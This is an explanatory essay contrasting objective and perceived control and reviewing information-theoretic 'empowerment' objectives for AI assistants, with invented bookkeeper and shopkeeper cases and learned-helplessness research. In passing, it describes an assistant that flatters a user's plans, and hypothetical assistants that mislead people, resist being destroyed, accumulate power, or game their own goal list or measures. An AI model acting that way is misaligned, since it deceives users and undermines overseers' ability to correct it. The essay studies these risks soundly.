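# Perceived and objective control, and what it means for an AI assistant to empower someone

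## Objective control, perceived control and the sense of agency

In psychology, control is a person's capacity to bring about what they want and prevent what they do not want. Psychologists have studied it steadily since the 1950s, and the field grew very large after 1966, when Julian Rotter published a questionnaire on whether people expect outcomes to depend on themselves or on luck and other people. Ellen Skinner puts the number of studies in the tens of thousands in her chapter for Reich and Infurna's collection *Perceived Control* (2017). These studies link believing that one has control with effort, persistence, school achievement and whether patients keep to a treatment.

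Some computer scientists propose that an AI assistant, a program that drafts, plans and carries out tasks at a person's request, should aim to *empower* that person, and they have written formulas for how much power somebody has. Most of these formulas measure what a person's actions can bring about and leave out what the person believes or feels. These formulas and measures of perceived control can therefore give opposite results for the same assistant. The assistant may let its user achieve results they could never have reached alone, while the user's skill fades and the work stops feeling like their own. It is not obvious whether such a person has more control than before or less.

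### Three meanings of one word

Part of the difficulty is the word "control", around which psychologists had coined more than 100 terms by the mid-1990s. *A guide to constructs of control* (Skinner, 1996) sorted these terms using two distinctions.

Skinner distinguishes objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. *Objective control* is the difference a person's actions can actually make to what happens, whatever the person believes. Subjective control, more often called *perceived control*, is a person's belief about how far their actions can bring about what they want. An experience of control is a feeling that arises while someone is trying to get something done. A later chapter by Skinner expresses the belief as "I can do it" and the experience as "I am making it happen", phrases taken from earlier work by Benzion Chanowitz and Ellen Langer. Cognitive scientists study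 a narrower part of that experience called the *sense of agency*, the feeling, during or just after an action, that one is causing it and its effects. *Felt control* can refer to both the belief and the feeling where the difference does not matter.

Skinner's second distinction is between the agents, means and ends of control, that is, who acts, by what route, and toward what result. People hold beliefs about the link between each pair. Little, Oettingen and Stetsenko (1995) used an interview for schoolchildren that covers each link separately. A child may believe that effort leads to good marks (means to end), that she is able to make the effort (agent to means), and that she can get good marks (agent to end). She can easily hold the first belief without the second, a possibility Albert Bandura emphasized in his work on self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out a particular course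 of action.

A person can therefore lose control either because the world stops responding to what they do or because they lose the ability to do the things it responds to. Skinner's chapter treats a responsive world and a capable person as both necessary for control. Doyle and Ilardi's *Sense of Control Requires Sense of Self* looks for both kinds of loss in a survey of 4,904 American adults, comparing people with a weak or unsettled sense of self with people who had been through hardship such as homelessness, crime or serious illness. Among the tenth of respondents with the most disturbed sense of self, only 0.75% scored in the top tenth for belief in their own control, against about 11% of everyone else. The gap was smaller for hardship, with 7.6% of the hardest-hit tenth reaching the top group, against 10.3% of the rest. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and the survey cannot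 show what causes what. One of the five questions about the self also asks whether the respondent lets others make their big decisions, which is close to asking about control directly. The distinction between the two kinds of loss does not depend on these numbers, though, and an assistant could plausibly prevent one while causing the other.

An assistant also makes it less clear who the agent is. A calculator is plainly a tool, but a program that chooses the method, does the work and reports back looks more like a second agent. Its user then has what psychologists call *proxy agency*, meaning she gets what she wants by having someone or something else act for her. This need not make her feel powerless. According to Skinner's chapter, a belief in powerful others can even strengthen a person's sense of control, provided they see those others as benevolent, responsive and acting for them.

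### How the three come apart

Objective control can exist without perceived control. Haidt and Rodin (1999) describe the classic demonstration in *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges*. In the 1960s, experimenters at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs electric shocks that the animals could not prevent, then moved them to a box from which they could escape. Dogs without that history easily learned to escape, but the shocked dogs made no effort. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that they were helpless and applied that lesson in the box, where it was false. Whether dogs have anything like beliefs is open to argument, but people can behave similarly. Thompson and Schlehofer report in *Perceived Control*, an overview for the US National Cancer Institute, that feelings of helplessness generally reduce people's attempts to change their situation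 even when effective action is available.

People can also perceive control they don't have. In *Developmental Change in Perceived Control*, Weisz (1980) had children draw cards blind from a shuffled deck, so nothing they did could affect the result. Kindergarteners still thought that age, practice, intelligence and effort made a difference, and they took a very good or very bad run as a sign of how hard someone was concentrating.

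The sense of agency can differ from both objective and perceived control. A beginner at darts vividly feels that his own arm has sent the dart into the wall, but doesn't believe he can hit the bullseye. A taxi passenger is rightly confident of reaching the station, but doesn't feel that she is driving there. Skinner's chapter explains this difference by tracing experiences of control to three things together: how far outcomes depend on what one does, how one interprets them, and one's own action. The passenger has a good deal of the first two but almost none of the third.

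Control without prediction is a harder case for the definition of objective control. *Effects of Predictability, Actual Controllability, and Awareness of Choice* (Cramer and Perreault, 2006) describes a diner who orders from a menu in a language she cannot read. The paper defines control in terms of making a difference, so she has control because her choice determines which dish arrives, even though she doesn't know what it will be. Researchers in Seligman's tradition had doubted that control without prediction could be arranged, but Cramer and Perreault found that people recognise it. In their study, 285 students chose whether to write their birth year with two digits or four, without knowing what the choice would affect. For some of them, it decided how long they would spend on a dull task. Those students rated their control higher than the others did, even when they had not yet learned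 how long their task would be.

Still, the diner cannot use her control to get the soup. The results that matter to someone who wants a particular thing are the ones she can bring about on purpose, and the two cases below count only those.

Psychologists have mostly studied perceived control rather than objective control. Haidt and Rodin complained that this research rests on an unspoken assumption that people's beliefs about control are what matter. There is also a practical reason for the focus on beliefs. Lachman, Neupert and Agrigoroaei (2011), in *The Relevance of Control Beliefs for Health and Aging*, point out that often nobody knows how much control a person actually has. For example, it is hard to tell how much a man of seventy could change the course of his own ageing, but he can fill in a questionnaire about how much control he believes he has.

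### Contingency

In the laboratory the actual amount can be known, because the experimenter sets it. The usual measure is *contingency*: the probability of an outcome if one acts, minus its probability if one does not. Suppose a light comes on 75% of the time when a person presses a button and 25% of the time when she leaves it alone. Then

contingency = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

Over 100 presses, the light comes on about 75 times. It would have come on about 25 times without the presses, so pressing accounts for the other 50. In a well-known 1979 experiment, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson used a similar button and light and set the degree of control at 0, 25, 50 or 75%.

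If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not a person presses the button, the contingency is zero. But if she presses every time, she sees the light follow three presses out of four, just as she would with the first button. To tell the two buttons apart, she has to sometimes leave this one alone, which people who want the light on tend not to do.

A contingency can also be negative. If the light comes on 25% of the time when she presses and 75% of the time when she doesn't, the contingency is −0.5. She has as much influence as before, but she now uses it by not pressing. Contingency also doesn't measure how often she succeeds. A light that comes on 95% of the time with a press and 45% without one also has a contingency of 0.5, but it is more satisfying to operate because it comes on more often.

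Contingency relates one action to one outcome. It does not measure how many different outcomes a person can bring about, so the formal work on AI systems uses broader measures, in units of information.

### Two invented cases

Two people will serve as test cases. Both are invented, and so are their numbers, which are small to keep the arithmetic easy.

The first, a bookkeeper, could reliably bring about 4 different results for her firm when working alone: a balanced ledger, a correct payroll, a tax return on time and a list of customers who owe money. With an AI assistant she can bring about 16, including cash forecasts and supplier comparisons that she would never have attempted alone. After a year the work no longer feels like hers, and she gives up on half of what she sets out to do, although the assistant could complete all of it. If her firm withdrew the assistant, she could now manage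 only 2 results, down from 4.

The second is a shopkeeper who could also reliably bring about 4 results, such as a window display that draws people in or a seasonal order that sells out. His assistant praises every plan he shows it, and he has stopped revising them. He now achieves each result only half the times he tries. If the results never happen without his trying, the contingency between his efforts and each result has dropped from 1 to 0.5. He hasn't noticed the drop and feels fully in control of his business.

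Setting the direction of objective control against the direction of felt control gives four combinations:

| | Felt control goes up | Felt control goes down |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective control goes up** | A learner passes her driving test and knows what she can now do | The bookkeeper, as long as she has the assistant |
| **Objective control goes down** | The shopkeeper | A clerk loses the right to set his own hours, and resents it |

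The learner has clearly gained control and the clerk has clearly lost it, because belief and fact move together in both cases. The shopkeeper and the bookkeeper are harder to judge. A psychologist using a questionnaire would conclude that using an assistant had left the shopkeeper better off and the bookkeeper worse off, while an engineer counting their options would conclude the opposite. Someone who watched only how their attempts turned out would see no difference, because both now succeed at about half of what they try. But the bookkeeper fails because she stops, and the shopkeeper fails because his plans are worse than he thinks.

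The bookkeeper's place in the table is also less certain than his. Her objective control has risen from 4 results to 16 if the assistant counts as part of what she can do, but has fallen from 4 to 2 if only her own abilities count. Her felt control has fallen in two ways. The work no longer feels like hers, which is a loss of the sense of agency. She has also given up, and the most likely explanation for that behaviour is a loss of perceived control. According to Skinner's summary of the research, people who believe that control is out of reach tend to withdraw and stop trying. She could have lost her sense of agency and kept her perceived control, as the taxi passenger does.

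Gaps between felt and objective control also don't last long. Skinner's chapter describes a loop in which people who doubt their control avoid difficult tasks or attempt them half-heartedly, so they learn less and actually become less able. A similar loop may explain the bookkeeper's drop from 4 results to 2, though lack of practice alone would also cause it.

Four views of control give different answers about these two people. On the options view, control is the range of results people can actually bring about with the tools and help they have. On the belief view, the control that matters is the control people believe they have, because that belief governs whether they try. On the competence view, control is what people can do through their own skill, so help that erodes the skill reduces their control even while it adds to their results. On the endorsement view, people have control when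 they act in ways they endorse as their own, whoever does the work. Psychologists call this autonomy, and Skinner's guide classifies it as a source of motivation separate from control.

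## The case for objective control

On the options view, empowering someone means widening the range of results she can actually bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open and without comparing their whole lives with and without it. They would also rather be rich than poor, and free than in prison. Salge and colleagues argue that the better situations have preparedness in common, since a person with more options is readier for whatever she turns out to want.

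An assistant built on this principle does not have to guess its user's goals, and guessing can go badly wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors and wrongly infers that a person is heading for door B when she wants door C. A robot that tries to widen her options would open both. It would leave the other two shut, because she would not fit through one and the other leads to the same place as C. The principle also favours clearing a hallway full of heavy objects over carrying the person to the far end, because she can then go wherever she likes.

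The other advantage of objective control is that it doesn't reward an assistant for flattery. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give high ratings to answers that merely please them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) lists manipulation among the faults that such training may produce. The shopkeeper's assistant, which praises every plan, would probably get high ratings. An objective that rewards it for widening his options would give it no credit for the praise, because the praise doesn't bring any new result within his reach.

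### Channel-capacity empowerment

The standard formula dates from 2005, when Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv borrowed channel capacity from communication theory. The channel capacity of a telephone line is the greatest amount of information it can reliably carry. The three researchers treated the world as the line, with a person's actions as the messages she sends and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end.

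The building block is mutual information, which for actions A and later states S is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(S) is an onlooker's uncertainty about how things will turn out, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after the onlooker learns what the person did. If learning this removes a lot of uncertainty, the person's actions make a lot of difference to the outcome.

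This quantity depends on how she happens to behave. Someone who does the same thing every day scores zero, however many other things she could do. The formula therefore takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions:

empowerment = the maximum, over all probability distributions p(a) on actions, of I(A; S).

Nobody has to behave in the way that achieves the maximum, which serves only to measure what the person could do.

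Each of the bookkeeper's actions has one certain result, so knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the result. The maximum then comes from choosing every result equally often, and the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of results. She had log₂ 4 = 2 bits working alone and has log₂ 16 = 4 bits with the assistant. If the firm withdrew the assistant after a year, she would have log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Each extra bit doubles the number of results she can reach.

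Unreliability lowers the score. Suppose a light switch has two positions, and the light obeys it 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. The best way to use it, for the purposes of the formula, is to choose each position half the time, which gives H(S) = 1 bit. Someone who knows the position is still uncertain by

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the empowerment is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A fault one time in ten costs almost half the capacity because nothing about the light shows which times were the faulty ones. If the lamp flashed red whenever it failed, the capacity would be 0.9 bits, since nine attempts in ten would carry a full bit and the others nothing. A switch that did the opposite 90% of the time would have the same 0.53 bits as the original. As with a negative contingency, anyone who knows how it behaves can use it just as well.

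The shopkeeper's empowerment depends on which actions are listed. If the list contains only his four kinds of attempt as he now makes them, and a failed attempt produces nothing, his empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to 1, because half his attempts carry the full 2 bits and the other half carry none. But he could still revise his plans, and empowerment is a maximum over everything he could do. If careful planning is on the list and would still work, he has 2 bits, as before. So praise doesn't raise an assistant's score on this measure, but it may not lower it either.

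### Influence a person cannot perceive

The original measure covers the influence that an agent's actuators, the parts with which it acts, can have on its own sensors. Salge and colleagues describe it as a combined measure of influence over the world and the ability to perceive that influence. An agent that scores zero has no influence it can perceive, but it may have a great deal that it cannot. If the bookkeeper tells her assistant to obtain lower bank charges, and it does so but she never finds out, the result adds nothing to her score. The restriction makes sense because Klyubin and his co-authors wanted a quantity that an animal or a robot could use to steer its own behaviour, and it cannot steer by effects it does not detect.

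Someone can perceive a result without believing that they control it. The bookkeeper can watch the ledger balance and think that the assistant did it all. Salge and colleagues come closer to the psychologists' distinction by separating an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's estimate of it, which can be wrong if its model of the world is wrong. The shopkeeper would estimate his empowerment at 2 bits, but the attempts he actually makes are worth 1 bit.

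They also show that knowing one's situation can raise empowerment and can never lower it. Suppose an electrician rewires a light switch at random each night, so that "up" means off on half of all days. Someone who doesn't know today's wiring can't choose whether the light is on, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If she can look up the wiring, it is 1 bit, even though the switch is the same. An assistant can therefore empower a person just by telling her about her situation.

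Most assistance methods drop the sensors and measure states of the world. Du and colleagues, for example, use the final state of the environment after a number of steps. In this version, the lower bank charges count whether or not the bookkeeper hears of them, so an assistant that maximises the score has much less reason to keep her informed. The world-state score is harder to game, though. A program could raise the original score by giving her a screen full of figures that respond to every click while nothing in the firm's accounts changes, and measuring the accounts themselves prevents this. But the world-state score has even less to do with how much control she perceives than the original does.

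### Assistants that maximise someone else's empowerment

For its first decade, the formula was mostly used to motivate artificial agents acting for themselves. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani applied it to people in a proposal to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Du and colleagues describe the proposal as part of a line of work that combines the human's empowerment, the robot's own empowerment, and the influence of one over the other. Salge and Polani gave that influence to the human, whose actions should be able to affect the robot's state.

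Du and colleagues then tried the idea with real users. Their assistant learns from its ordinary reward plus a bonus proportional to the human's empowerment. In a simulated grid, they trapped a person at the centre behind four blocks that only the robot could move. A rival robot inferred the person's goal from two candidates. When the true goal was one of them, it always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing, it succeeded in 55% of 100 trials. In its failures, it had put a block on the true goal, and the person waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence. The empowerment robot succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. Inferring the goal is the better method if an assistant can be confident about which few goals are possible.

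The user study used a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft with three thrusters. Each of 20 people played 50 rounds with each of two copilot programs, which could override the player's inputs but could not see the landing site. One copilot received a bonus that stood in for empowerment. At each moment it simulated ten random continuations of the flight, and the bonus was larger the more widely the craft's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus. They also rated their control over the craft higher with the bonus copilot, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they had asked. Some players said the bonus copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the sideways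 thrusters.

When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. Salge and colleagues had warned that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that leaves it with few further options. A craft on the ground has very few, so an assistant that tries to preserve someone's options can stop them from reaching their goal.

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They reasoned that writing predictable text wastes a programmer's influence, because an action that anyone could have predicted carries almost no information about what comes next. Their assistant is meant to write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. To train it, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of a program was, then taught the assistant to produce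 the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The method needs no human ratings, and another language model wrote the training programs.

In a blind comparison, 18 people worked on a Python problem with this assistant and with an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. They preferred the trained assistant 78% of the time. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the untrained assistant, and later deleted less of what they accepted. They did not rate its suggestions as significantly more relevant.

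These results show that programmers like an assistant that stops at suitable points. They don't show that the programmers could bring about more, since the study compared preferences and editing behaviour. The method's link to empowerment is also loose, because the unpredictability of an action only sets an upper limit on the information it can carry about the future, and an unpredictable action may carry very little. A variable's name is hard to predict and hardly matters, but the assistant would stop for it just as it would for a choice of algorithm. The study used a small model and small competitive programming problems, so it is unclear how well the method would work in an assistant that carries out whole projects.

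All of these methods serve one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) asked how such help affects other people nearby. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant may keep reserving the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise their own work. Yang and colleagues say that an assistant *disempowers* a bystander if the bystander's actions carry less information about future states than they would with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Their measure, called effective empowerment, uses the bystander's actual behaviour rather than the behaviour that would carry the most information.

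They proved that the assistant disempowers the bystander if it favours actions that help the user and hurt the bystander, and the bystander's resulting losses outweigh any gains elsewhere. They then generated grids in which a simulated user and a simulated bystander walk to their goals among boxes that the assistant can move. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the grids. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. These figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in offices, but they show that an assistant can disempower people without aiming to, just because its objective doesn't refer to them.

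### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of getting what one wants. They propose a different score. For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that she would reach it if she pursued it, with a discount for reaching it late. Her power is then

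I = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of C(g)^ζ.

The assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how she would pursue each one, including her mistakes and what she expects other people to do, but it does not need to know which goal she actually has.

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. With ζ = 1, four goals, each of which she would reach half the time, are worth as much as two certain ones, since both sums are 2 and give a score of 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham think that certain options should be worth more, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. They choose 2 by an argument from symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k results for certain has log₂ k bits. If instead each result happens with probability 1/k whatever she does, chance alone determines the result, and the score should be equally far below zero, which requires ζ = 2.

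The bookkeeper's figures stay at 2 and 4 bits if she would reach every goal she pursued, though a model that allowed for her giving up would bring the 4 down. The shopkeeper now has

log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

This score falls even though he could still revise his plans, because it depends on what he would do. Channel capacity did not reflect the loss because it depends on the best he could do. A score of zero seems harsh, however, since he still gets what he tries for half the time, yet scores the same as a man who faces a single outcome that nothing he does can change. An exponent of 2 makes the formula tidy, but a smaller one would describe him better.

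The new score also handles the diner with the unreadable menu. If there are four dishes, her channel capacity is 2 bits. But she has only a one in four chance of getting the dish she wants, the same as if the kitchen chose at random, so her score across the four possible goals is log₂(4 × (1/4)²) = −2 bits. A waiter who translates the menu raises her score to 2 bits.

Long menus can also lower the score. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. With 4 options she has about 1.6 bits, with 19 she has about 2.4, and with 100 she has only 1.5, because she often picks the wrong one. Her channel capacity would keep rising, to 6.6 bits at 100. An assistant that maximised goal-attainment power would therefore stop adding options at some point. For similar reasons, it would sometimes ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham calculate that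 it should ask the user to confirm once before it acts if she gives the wrong order one time in ten and delay matters little to her.

They also use the score to protect bystanders. To combine several people's power, they add up 2^(−ξI) for each person and take minus the logarithm of the total. Here I is a person's power in bits, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours the people with the least power. Suppose ξ = 1 and a user and a bystander have 1 bit each. The total is ½ + ½ = 1, so their combined power is 0. If an assistant pushes the bystander down to 0 bits, the bystander's term becomes 1. The user's term shrinks as the user gains power but never reaches zero, so the total stays above 1 and no gain to the user can bring their combined power back up to 0.

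Dependence on the assistant is a harder problem for this objective. By default, an assistant gets full credit for the bookkeeper's 4 bits, even though she would have only 1 without it. Heitzig and Potham suggest building into the assistant's planning a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working or start acting against people. It would then have a reason to keep her able to do the work herself. They present this as an optional addition to the basic objective.

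They acknowledge other drawbacks. The assistant might mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helped them coordinate. It might refuse to let anyone destroy it, since people who rely on it would permanently lose power. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to others. The risk of deception weakens the claim that flattery does not raise the score. The score depends on how a person would behave, so a falsehood that made her act more effectively would raise it. So far the proposal consists of proofs and small worked examples, and it has not been tested on people.

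### Influence without results

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two scores through a third quantity. *Goal revelation* is how much an onlooker would learn about a person's goal by watching everything that happens. If she is equally likely to have any of four goals, the onlooker starts out uncertain by 2 bits, and revelation is the amount by which watching reduces that uncertainty. The quantities form a chain:

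a floor set by goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ the information her actual actions carry ≤ channel-capacity empowerment.

The upper links hold because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does, and because the maximum is taken over a set of ways of acting that includes her actual behaviour. The lowest link holds because when people reliably get what they pursue, an onlooker can guess their goals from the results. A standard inequality converts the onlooker's rate of correct guesses into a minimum amount of information. This step requires that no course of events satisfies two goals at once.

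The chain does not work in the other direction, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example of each way it fails. In one, a person has four possible goals and three moves. An assistant can give her a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals and block the way to the goals. At each move she can flip a switch or leave the board alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, and her empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Alternatively, the assistant can freeze the switches and open the way. She can then reach one of the four goals at one of the three moves, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the board, even though she could not reach any of her goals.

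Suppose a person has two goals, and her interface delivers the one she is after 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a recognisable way. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, so that trying for either goal produces the other, she never gets what she wants. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an onlooker who knows about the swap can read her goal from what happens, and channel capacity does not change either. Defenders of channel capacity can reply that she need only notice the swap and press the other button. That is a fair reply when there are two buttons, but with hundreds of settings she might never work out which one to use. An objective that scores both interfaces equally gives an assistant no reason to prefer the one that works.

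The paper is a preprint, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, carried out the derivations and drafted the text. But both cases are simple enough to check by hand, and the figures are right. They also compared the scores in 50,000 random one-step situations that excluded both kinds of failure, split into groups of fifty. Empowerment and revelation ranked the same situation highest in 58% of the groups, compared with the 2% expected by chance. An assistant could still do well on one score and worse on another.

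Channel capacity fails in the switchboard case because it counts every difference a person could make in the world as worth making. Goal-attainment power succeeds only because its list of goals, which someone has to write, leaves out the switches. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a designer could get the list wrong or rig it, so they consider making every possible state of the world a goal. But then the switches count again, and the objective goes back to favouring the board. So on the options view, an assistant can do without a guess at what its user wants today, but it seems to need some view of what people might reasonably want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an assistant rewarded for goal-attainment power could game the choice of list.

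The preprint also contains a practical measure. Calculating goal-attainment power requires knowing what a person would do in pursuit of goals she may never have, and no record contains that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a *satisfaction floor*, a minimum for goal revelation that an analyst can estimate from logs of people using a deployed system. It needs the number of possible goals N and two averages: P, how often users reach the goal they are pursuing, and K, how many goals a typical session satisfies, whether or not the user intended them. K/N is then the rate at which a session would satisfy a given goal by chance, and the floor is

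P × log₂ (P ÷ K/N) + (1 − P) × log₂ ((1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N)).

Before the shopkeeper had the assistant, N = 4 and P = K = 1, so the floor was 2 bits. Now P = K = 0.5, and the floor is about 0.6 bits. The calculation would use his records and not his opinion of how he is doing, so it would show a loss that he has not noticed.

The floor alone can mislead. If an interface with two goals always delivered the wrong one, P would be 0 and the floor would be 1 bit, so the analyst must also check that P is above chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training an assistant on the floor, since a system rewarded on its own measurement has an incentive to corrupt it. The logs must also record what each user was trying to do in each session, so someone has to ask the users or guess.

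## The case for perceived control

On the belief view, a person gains little from control she does not believe in, because her belief decides whether she tries. The bookkeeper's assistant has put 16 results within her reach, but she gives up on half of what she sets out to do. Goal-attainment power, which depends on what a person would actually do, shows how much this costs her. If she reaches each of the 16 results half the times she pursues it, her score is

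log₂ (16 × 0.5²) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits,

which is what she had when she worked alone. On this measure, her giving up cancels everything the assistant added.

A mistaken belief that one has no control is also hard to correct. Someone convinced that pressing a button is pointless never presses it, so she never sees evidence that it works. An overconfident person keeps acting and sees some of the results, although the shopkeeper has seen his results and still hasn't noticed that he is doing worse.

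### Shock with and without control

The best-known evidence for the belief view is the research on helpless dogs at the University of Pennsylvania, which began by accident, as Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability*. While training dogs to associate a tone with a shock, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier noticed that most of the dogs later failed to learn to escape shock by jumping a barrier. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, then graduate students in the same laboratory, suspected that the cause was the dogs' lack of control over the shocks. To test this, they needed an experiment that separated the effect of lacking control from the effect of the shocks themselves, which might have exhausted or frightened the dogs.

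Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, used 24 dogs in three groups of eight. Two groups spent a session in a harness that held each dog in a hammock, with a yoke keeping its head between two panels, and received 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. One group could end each shock by pressing a panel with the head, and soon learned to do so. In the *yoked* group, the panels did nothing. Each shock in this group lasted as long as the average of the corresponding shock in the group that could press, so the yoked dogs' shocks became shorter as the other dogs learned. The third group received no shocks in the harness.

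A day later, every dog had ten trials in a shuttle box, two compartments separated by a barrier as high as the dog's shoulder. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a current ran through the floor. The dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier before the current started, or end it by jumping afterward. If it didn't jump, the trial stopped 60 seconds after the lights dimmed.

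| | Dogs that could end the first shocks | Yoked dogs | Dogs with no earlier shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures to escape, out of 10 | 2.63 | 7.25 | 2.25 |
| Average time before jumping (seconds) | 27.0 | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The yoked dogs and the dogs that could end the shock by pressing received the same number of shocks, at the same strength and for the same average time. The contingency between pressing and relief was zero for the yoked dogs and positive for the others, so the gap between 7.25 failures and 2.63 can be attributed to control. Comparing the yoked dogs with the unshocked dogs could not have isolated the effect of control, because the yoked dogs had suffered both shock and lack of control.

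The groups weren't perfectly matched, because Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs that never learned to press, which could have left only quick learners in the group that could press. One of the two escaped normally when tested in the shuttle box two days later, but the other was too ill to test. Seligman and Maier also argued that the yoked dogs hadn't simply got used to shock, since the dogs that could press should then have got used to it too. Nor, they argued, had the yoked dogs learned some movement that got in the way of jumping, because dogs that Overmier and Seligman had earlier paralysed with curare during the shocks also failed to escape afterwards.

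In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the shuttle box before receiving shocks they could not stop in the harness. These dogs pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience, and they still escaped when they returned to the box. Another nine dogs first received shocks in the shuttle box that they could not end by jumping, and this gave them no protection. Baratta and colleagues call the protective effect of earlier control *immunization*.

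The procedure was cruel. Seligman and Maier strapped dogs down and repeatedly gave them shocks they could not escape, and one dog died during the treatment. In the second experiment, a dog that never escaped received 2,000 seconds of shock in the shuttle box, more than half an hour. Maier's later work used rats, which also received inescapable shocks.

### The original theory

Seligman and Maier's theory explains how the yoked dogs learned to be helpless. A dog struggles when first shocked because it expects struggling to help. In the harness, the yoked dog learns that a shock is as likely to end if it does nothing as if it presses, pulls or barks. It stops expecting struggling to help, so it struggles less, both in the harness and in the shuttle box.

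The same lesson made it harder for the dogs to learn from success. Some yoked dogs jumped the barrier and ended the shock, then went back to enduring it on later trials. For a dog without that history, one escape reliably predicts more. So even a success may not correct a belief that one has no control.

Most psychologists of learning at the time thought that animals learned only from actions and results that occurred close together. But to learn that an action makes no difference, an animal must also keep track of what happens when it doesn't act. Seligman and Maier proposed that dogs can do this, which means they are sensitive to contingency.

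The effect also appears in people. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) gave people either an unpleasant tone they could not escape or problems they could not solve, then tested them on escaping noise or solving anagrams. People who had faced either task did worse on both tests. A general expectation about whether effort works is a more natural explanation than a learned movement, which can't have carried over because escaping a noise and solving an anagram have no movement in common.

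### Belief when the events stay the same

In the dog experiments, belief and objective control changed together. Hiroto (1974) varied belief separately by telling some participants that escaping a noise depended on skill and others that it depended on chance. Those told it depended on chance were more helpless, as were people with an external *locus of control*, a general expectation that outcomes depend on luck or other people rather than on oneself. The effect of the instructions is the most direct support for the belief view, because the instructions changed neither the noise nor the means of escaping it.

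Around the same time, David Glass and Jerome Singer studied how loud noise affects people after it stops. They gave some participants a switch that would end the noise and asked them to use it only if they had to. Afterwards, these participants did better than people without a switch on tasks such as proofreading, although hardly any of them had used it. A popular retelling in Squash Magazine describes students who heard recordings of a jet aircraft from the next room. Its procedural details may be unreliable, but it reports the same main result and concludes that the perception of control was enough.

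However, if the switch worked, the people who had it could have stopped the noise, so they had more objective control too. The experiment separated having control from using it, but not perceived control from objective control. Still, a switch that nobody presses can only help people who know about it. A working switch hidden under the desk would give them the same options without calming them. Knowing about the switch might also have reassured people that the noise could never get worse than they were willing to stand.

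More recent evidence points the same way, though it is only correlational. Fielder et al. (2025) studied people trying to stop a spinning wheel in a game. In samples of 473 and 201 people, those who felt more in control reported less stress, after adjusting for how difficult they found the game. But stress could make people feel less in control, and people who stop the wheel more often also win more often, which could explain their lower stress.

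### Helplessness as the default

Almost fifty years after the dog experiments, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their theory that animals learn to be passive. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, they concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals can learn that they have control.

The original theory had always fit some of the evidence poorly. After a single session of inescapable shock, the effect usually lasted only two or three days, which is odd if the animal has learned something about the world. Inescapable shock also disturbed animals' sleep, reduced their appetite and made them more fearful, and an expectation that effort is useless does not obviously explain all of these effects.

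Experiments on the brains of rats forced the change. One rat could end shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while a yoked partner received identical shocks that it could not end. Baratta and colleagues report that inescapable shock strongly activated serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. Blocking those cells prevented the passivity that otherwise followed, and activating them with a drug produced the same effects without any shock.

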